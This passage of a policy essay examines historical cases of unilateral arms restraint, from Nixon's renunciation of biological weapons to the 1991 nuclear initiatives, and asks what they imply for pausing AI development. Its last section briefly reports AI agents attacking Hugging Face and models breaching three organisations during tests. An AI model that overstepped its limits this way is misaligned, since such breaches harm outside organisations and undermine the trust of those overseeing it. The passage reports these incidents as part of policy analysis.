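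In Etzioni's account, the exchange slowed partly because its success had raised hopes for further agreements higher than Kennedy's administration wanted. West Germany was also objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Belfer Center essay argues that Etzioni overlooked steps that continued under President Johnson. Even so, a government that plans a long series of steps has to keep the support of its allies and voters, and GRIT mainly covers how to deal with the rival.

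### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. He attached no conditions, and Bidgood and Revill find no sign that he discussed the decision with Moscow first. From July 1971, the United States publicly destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities. It invited the Soviet health minister to a converted site, and he accepted.

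When Nixon made his announcement, the Soviet Union was insisting on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate treaty on biological weapons, and by March 1971 it had proposed one. In August 1971 the two countries presented identical drafts of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972.

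Bidgood and Revill think Nixon's step helped bring this about, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to cooperate. Its relations with China were deteriorating and the arms race was expensive. Both superpowers also seem to have used the convention as a step toward nuclear agreements that mattered more to them. Britain had already proposed a separate biological treaty.

The Americans gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's scientific advisers thought the weapons were slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and had a short shelf life. The United States also had a huge nuclear arsenal and kept its chemical weapons. The government was also under pressure over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, including a petition with 5,000 signatures calling for a policy review.

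The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it by running a large secret programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The Soviet Union appears to have taken advantage of American restraint, though its commanders may not have believed that restraint was real. Sergei Rogov of the Russian Academy of Sciences later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would have distrusted American assurances whatever the Americans did to prove them. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American work on the weapons continued after 1969.

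Better evidence of American restraint might have reduced the Soviet effort if fear of a hidden American programme drove it, which would make the two sides' choices strategic complements. But if the Soviet Union wanted an advantage that its rival had given up, the choices were strategic substitutes, and better evidence could have made things worse. Rogov's remark suggests fear, but it is one official's recollection long afterwards. In either case, a tour of a converted facility couldn't rule out secret laboratories elsewhere.

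### A test moratorium that Washington didn't join

On 28 July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August. The halt would last until the new year, or longer if the United States stopped too. Gorbachev extended it several times, and it lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He ended it after another American test in February 1987.

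Reagan's officials refused partly because they saw no satisfactory way to verify the halt. They also remembered that Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. The United States was midway through a modernisation programme begun in 1981, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished its own. Some officials believed that Moscow had carried out unusually many tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that the Americans would be unable to catch up.

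Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. They seem to have been at least partly right, since a Soviet document from 1986 describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons and weapons in space. Gorbachev may still have sincerely wanted to end the arms race, because a government can want both better relations and a military benefit. But a rival has good reason to check whether the other side's restraint would also give that side a military benefit.

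The way Gorbachev announced the halt made matters worse. He wrote to Reagan only a day before telling the world, and the White House took this to mean he wanted publicity more than an agreement. It hurried to publish a counteroffer before his public statement, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. The Soviet news agency then dismissed the invitation as a distraction, so within about two days each government had given the other a reason to doubt it.

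The moratorium seems to have had some effect later. American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 the two countries jointly measured tests at each other's sites, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed by putting testing back on the agenda. They also cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argues Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western distrust.

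It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. In September 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites, so the visits were an American idea that the Soviet Union eventually accepted. In terms of the earlier models, the United States' best reply was to keep testing whatever the Soviet Union did. Testing was already attractive to the Americans before the Soviet pause, and 19 months of Soviet restraint did not change that.

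### Matching withdrawals in 1991

The quickest and largest response to a unilateral step came six years later. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in American nuclear forces, and Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts eight days later. Their main commitments were as follows.

| | Bush | Gorbachev |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles |
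| Weapons at sea | Remove tactical weapons from ships and attack submarines | Remove tactical weapons from ships and multipurpose submarines |
| Bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles | Take those due for elimination under a recent treaty off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | Stop work on a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
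| Nuclear tests | No new commitment | Stop for a year |

Bush announced further steps in January 1992, and Yeltsin replied for Russia the next day. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American nuclear stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994, its largest cut in so short a time. The 1991 steps were only one cause, since the Cold War was ending and the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty on long-range weapons in July 1991.

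Bush acted without waiting for an agreement because he was worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. In August, a group of Soviet hardliners had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed after three days, but thousands of nuclear artillery shells were scattered across the western Soviet Union. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* called them "a potential disaster waiting to happen". Bush wanted Moscow to collect and secure such weapons, and he cut his own to encourage this. A small group of officials prepared the plan in three weeks, according to Koch's account in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*.

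Gorbachev had good reasons to accept quickly. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. The Soviet defence minister had suggested a ban on tactical nuclear weapons that same month. The Soviet economy was in crisis, and an official estimated in October that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Gorbachev still had to persuade some of his advisers that the American offer was genuine.

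Both countries had also finished building up their forces. The Americans had just shown in the Gulf War how much they could do with accurate conventional weapons, and the US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear missiles from its surface ships. Because both sides had so many reasons to make the same cuts, we can learn little from the Soviet response about how a determined competitor would react. It does suggest that a unilateral step can quickly achieve something both sides already want, because nobody has to spend years negotiating the wording.

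Bush also handled the announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had in 1985. Before Bush's televised speech, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev, and Bush then telephoned him. Bidgood and Revill can't tell whether this mattered more than the good relations between the two leaders or the scale of the cuts. All of this happened on the same day, so the notice was again very short, and trust between the leaders may have been the more important difference.

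This approach was fast, but the pledges were politically rather than legally binding and had no means of verification, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. The United States promised to keep tactical weapons off its ships only in "normal circumstances", which implied that it might put them back in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. More than three decades later, Russia and the United States still have no treaty limiting short-range nuclear weapons.

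Gorbachev's one-year halt to nuclear testing had a more lasting effect than the rest of his package might suggest. Yeltsin extended it, and it prompted members of both American parties to introduce a bill for a one-year US halt. Bush signed the halt into law in October 1992, and Bidgood and Revill note that the United States has not resumed nuclear testing since. Washington had rejected a Soviet testing halt in 1985, but it responded with its own once the Cold War was over.

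### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Such unequal cuts would have been very difficult to arrange through matching voluntary steps.

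Unilateral steps may have helped bring about the treaty. The Soviet Union had walked out of talks on these missiles in 1983, and Bidgood and Revill quote the historian Raymond Garthoff's view that Gorbachev's determination to resume dialogue laid the foundation for the treaty. His testing moratorium was part of that effort. People who favour negotiating from strength can point to another cause, the American missiles that NATO began placing in Western Europe in 1983, which gave Moscow something to gain from a ban. Both accounts may be right, and one treaty can't show how much each factor mattered.

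The inspections ended in 2001, after the missiles had been destroyed and the agreed inspection period had expired. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729, and announced its withdrawal in February 2019. Inspections had supported the treaty while the missiles were being destroyed, but they ended years before this dispute and could not settle it. An AI agreement would face the same problem if monitoring stopped while the countries still had the means to resume the race.

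The day after the withdrawal, Russia unilaterally promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until the United States deployed them there. In 2020 it offered mutual inspections and said it would keep the 9M729 out of its European territory if NATO took matching steps. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, and Russia ended it in August 2025, citing American deployments.

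Dmitry Stefanovich, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks the moratorium slowed the missile race in Europe somewhat. He concedes that critics attribute the slowdown to Russia's lack of industrial capacity to deploy such missiles. Washington also had little reason to trust a promise about missiles from a government it had just accused of secretly breaking a treaty on them. Unilateral steps can gain credibility from an earlier verified agreement, but probably lose it if that agreement was broken.

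### When does a rival follow?

Bidgood and Revill compare the steps of 1969, 1985 and 1991 and suggest that restraint works better when weapons development has levelled off. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had both finished modernising, and both cut their forces. In 1985 only the Soviet Union was nearly finished, and the United States refused to stop. They also find that a rival must already have some trust to read a friendly step correctly. This limits what unilateral steps can do, because governments most want to use them when trust is lowest. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases can only suggest such patterns.

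AI development in 2026 is far from levelling off. If the United States paused just after finishing a large training run, Chinese officials could complain, as Reagan did in 1985, that the other side had finished its work and now wanted everyone else to stop. A pause would look more sincere in the middle of a project, when the leader would give up more by stopping. It would also help to tell the rival privately well before the public announcement and to offer to let it verify the pause.

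Because of a selection problem, the historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem about whether rivals exploit restraint. Governments tend to give up weapons they don't much need, so a rival gains little by keeping them. The United States renounced germ weapons while relying on nuclear ones, and in 1991 the US and Soviet governments were withdrawing weapons that had become a burden. Pausing alone at the frontier of AI would mean giving up something valuable. The record contains few examples of a state doing that, probably because leaders feared what the rival would do.

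Some recent unilateral steps have also failed to persuade rivals. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Other governments supported the idea at the United Nations, and 54 space companies from 17 countries endorsed it, but Russia and China reacted negatively. Tong Zhao, another contributor to the study, thinks Moscow and Beijing are now more likely to oppose a sensible proposal if it comes from Washington. He suggests that countries outside the rivalry introduce such proposals instead. For AI, that could mean asking a neutral state to propose shared limits before either competitor claims credit for them.

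Zhao also mentions a current worry that restraint could embolden a rival. China has proposed that nuclear states promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Countries in the region fear that if the United States made this promise, China would be more willing to attack US allies with conventional forces. This fear is not an established finding, but it shows how a limit on one weapon can leave a rival freer to use another.

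Unilateral restraint can also last without leading to anything further. India and Pakistan have each kept to a voluntary halt on nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, without inspectors to verify compliance. Rabia Akhtar, who contributed the South Asian example to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks such measures buy time and make behaviour more predictable, but may not lead to broader agreements. Both countries have continued to modernise their arsenals. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack AI programmes might last under similar conditions.

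### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies have also tried unilateral restraint. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under Gan's model, a country should follow much the same rule. But this rule makes the company's commitment weakest in a close race, when hurrying is most tempting.

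That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after security incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the company later stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Each company was responding to its own failures, so the pauses are not evidence that restraint by one competitor persuades another.

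The exchange in September was closer to what Osgood had in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, without waiting for others to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping development, and after the summer's incidents both firms had reasons to reassure the public and the government regardless of what the other did.

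Even a clear case of one company following another would be weak evidence about states. OpenAI and Anthropic operate under the same government, which could regulate both and punish either for breaking the rules, but the United States and China have no government above them to enforce a promise. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, but it doesn't have to fear invasion, and it can't threaten its competitor with war. The Chinese AI figures who declined to slow down when the American companies did were responding to competitors in a rival state, so their refusal is probably the more relevant evidence, though they weren't speaking for the Chinese government.
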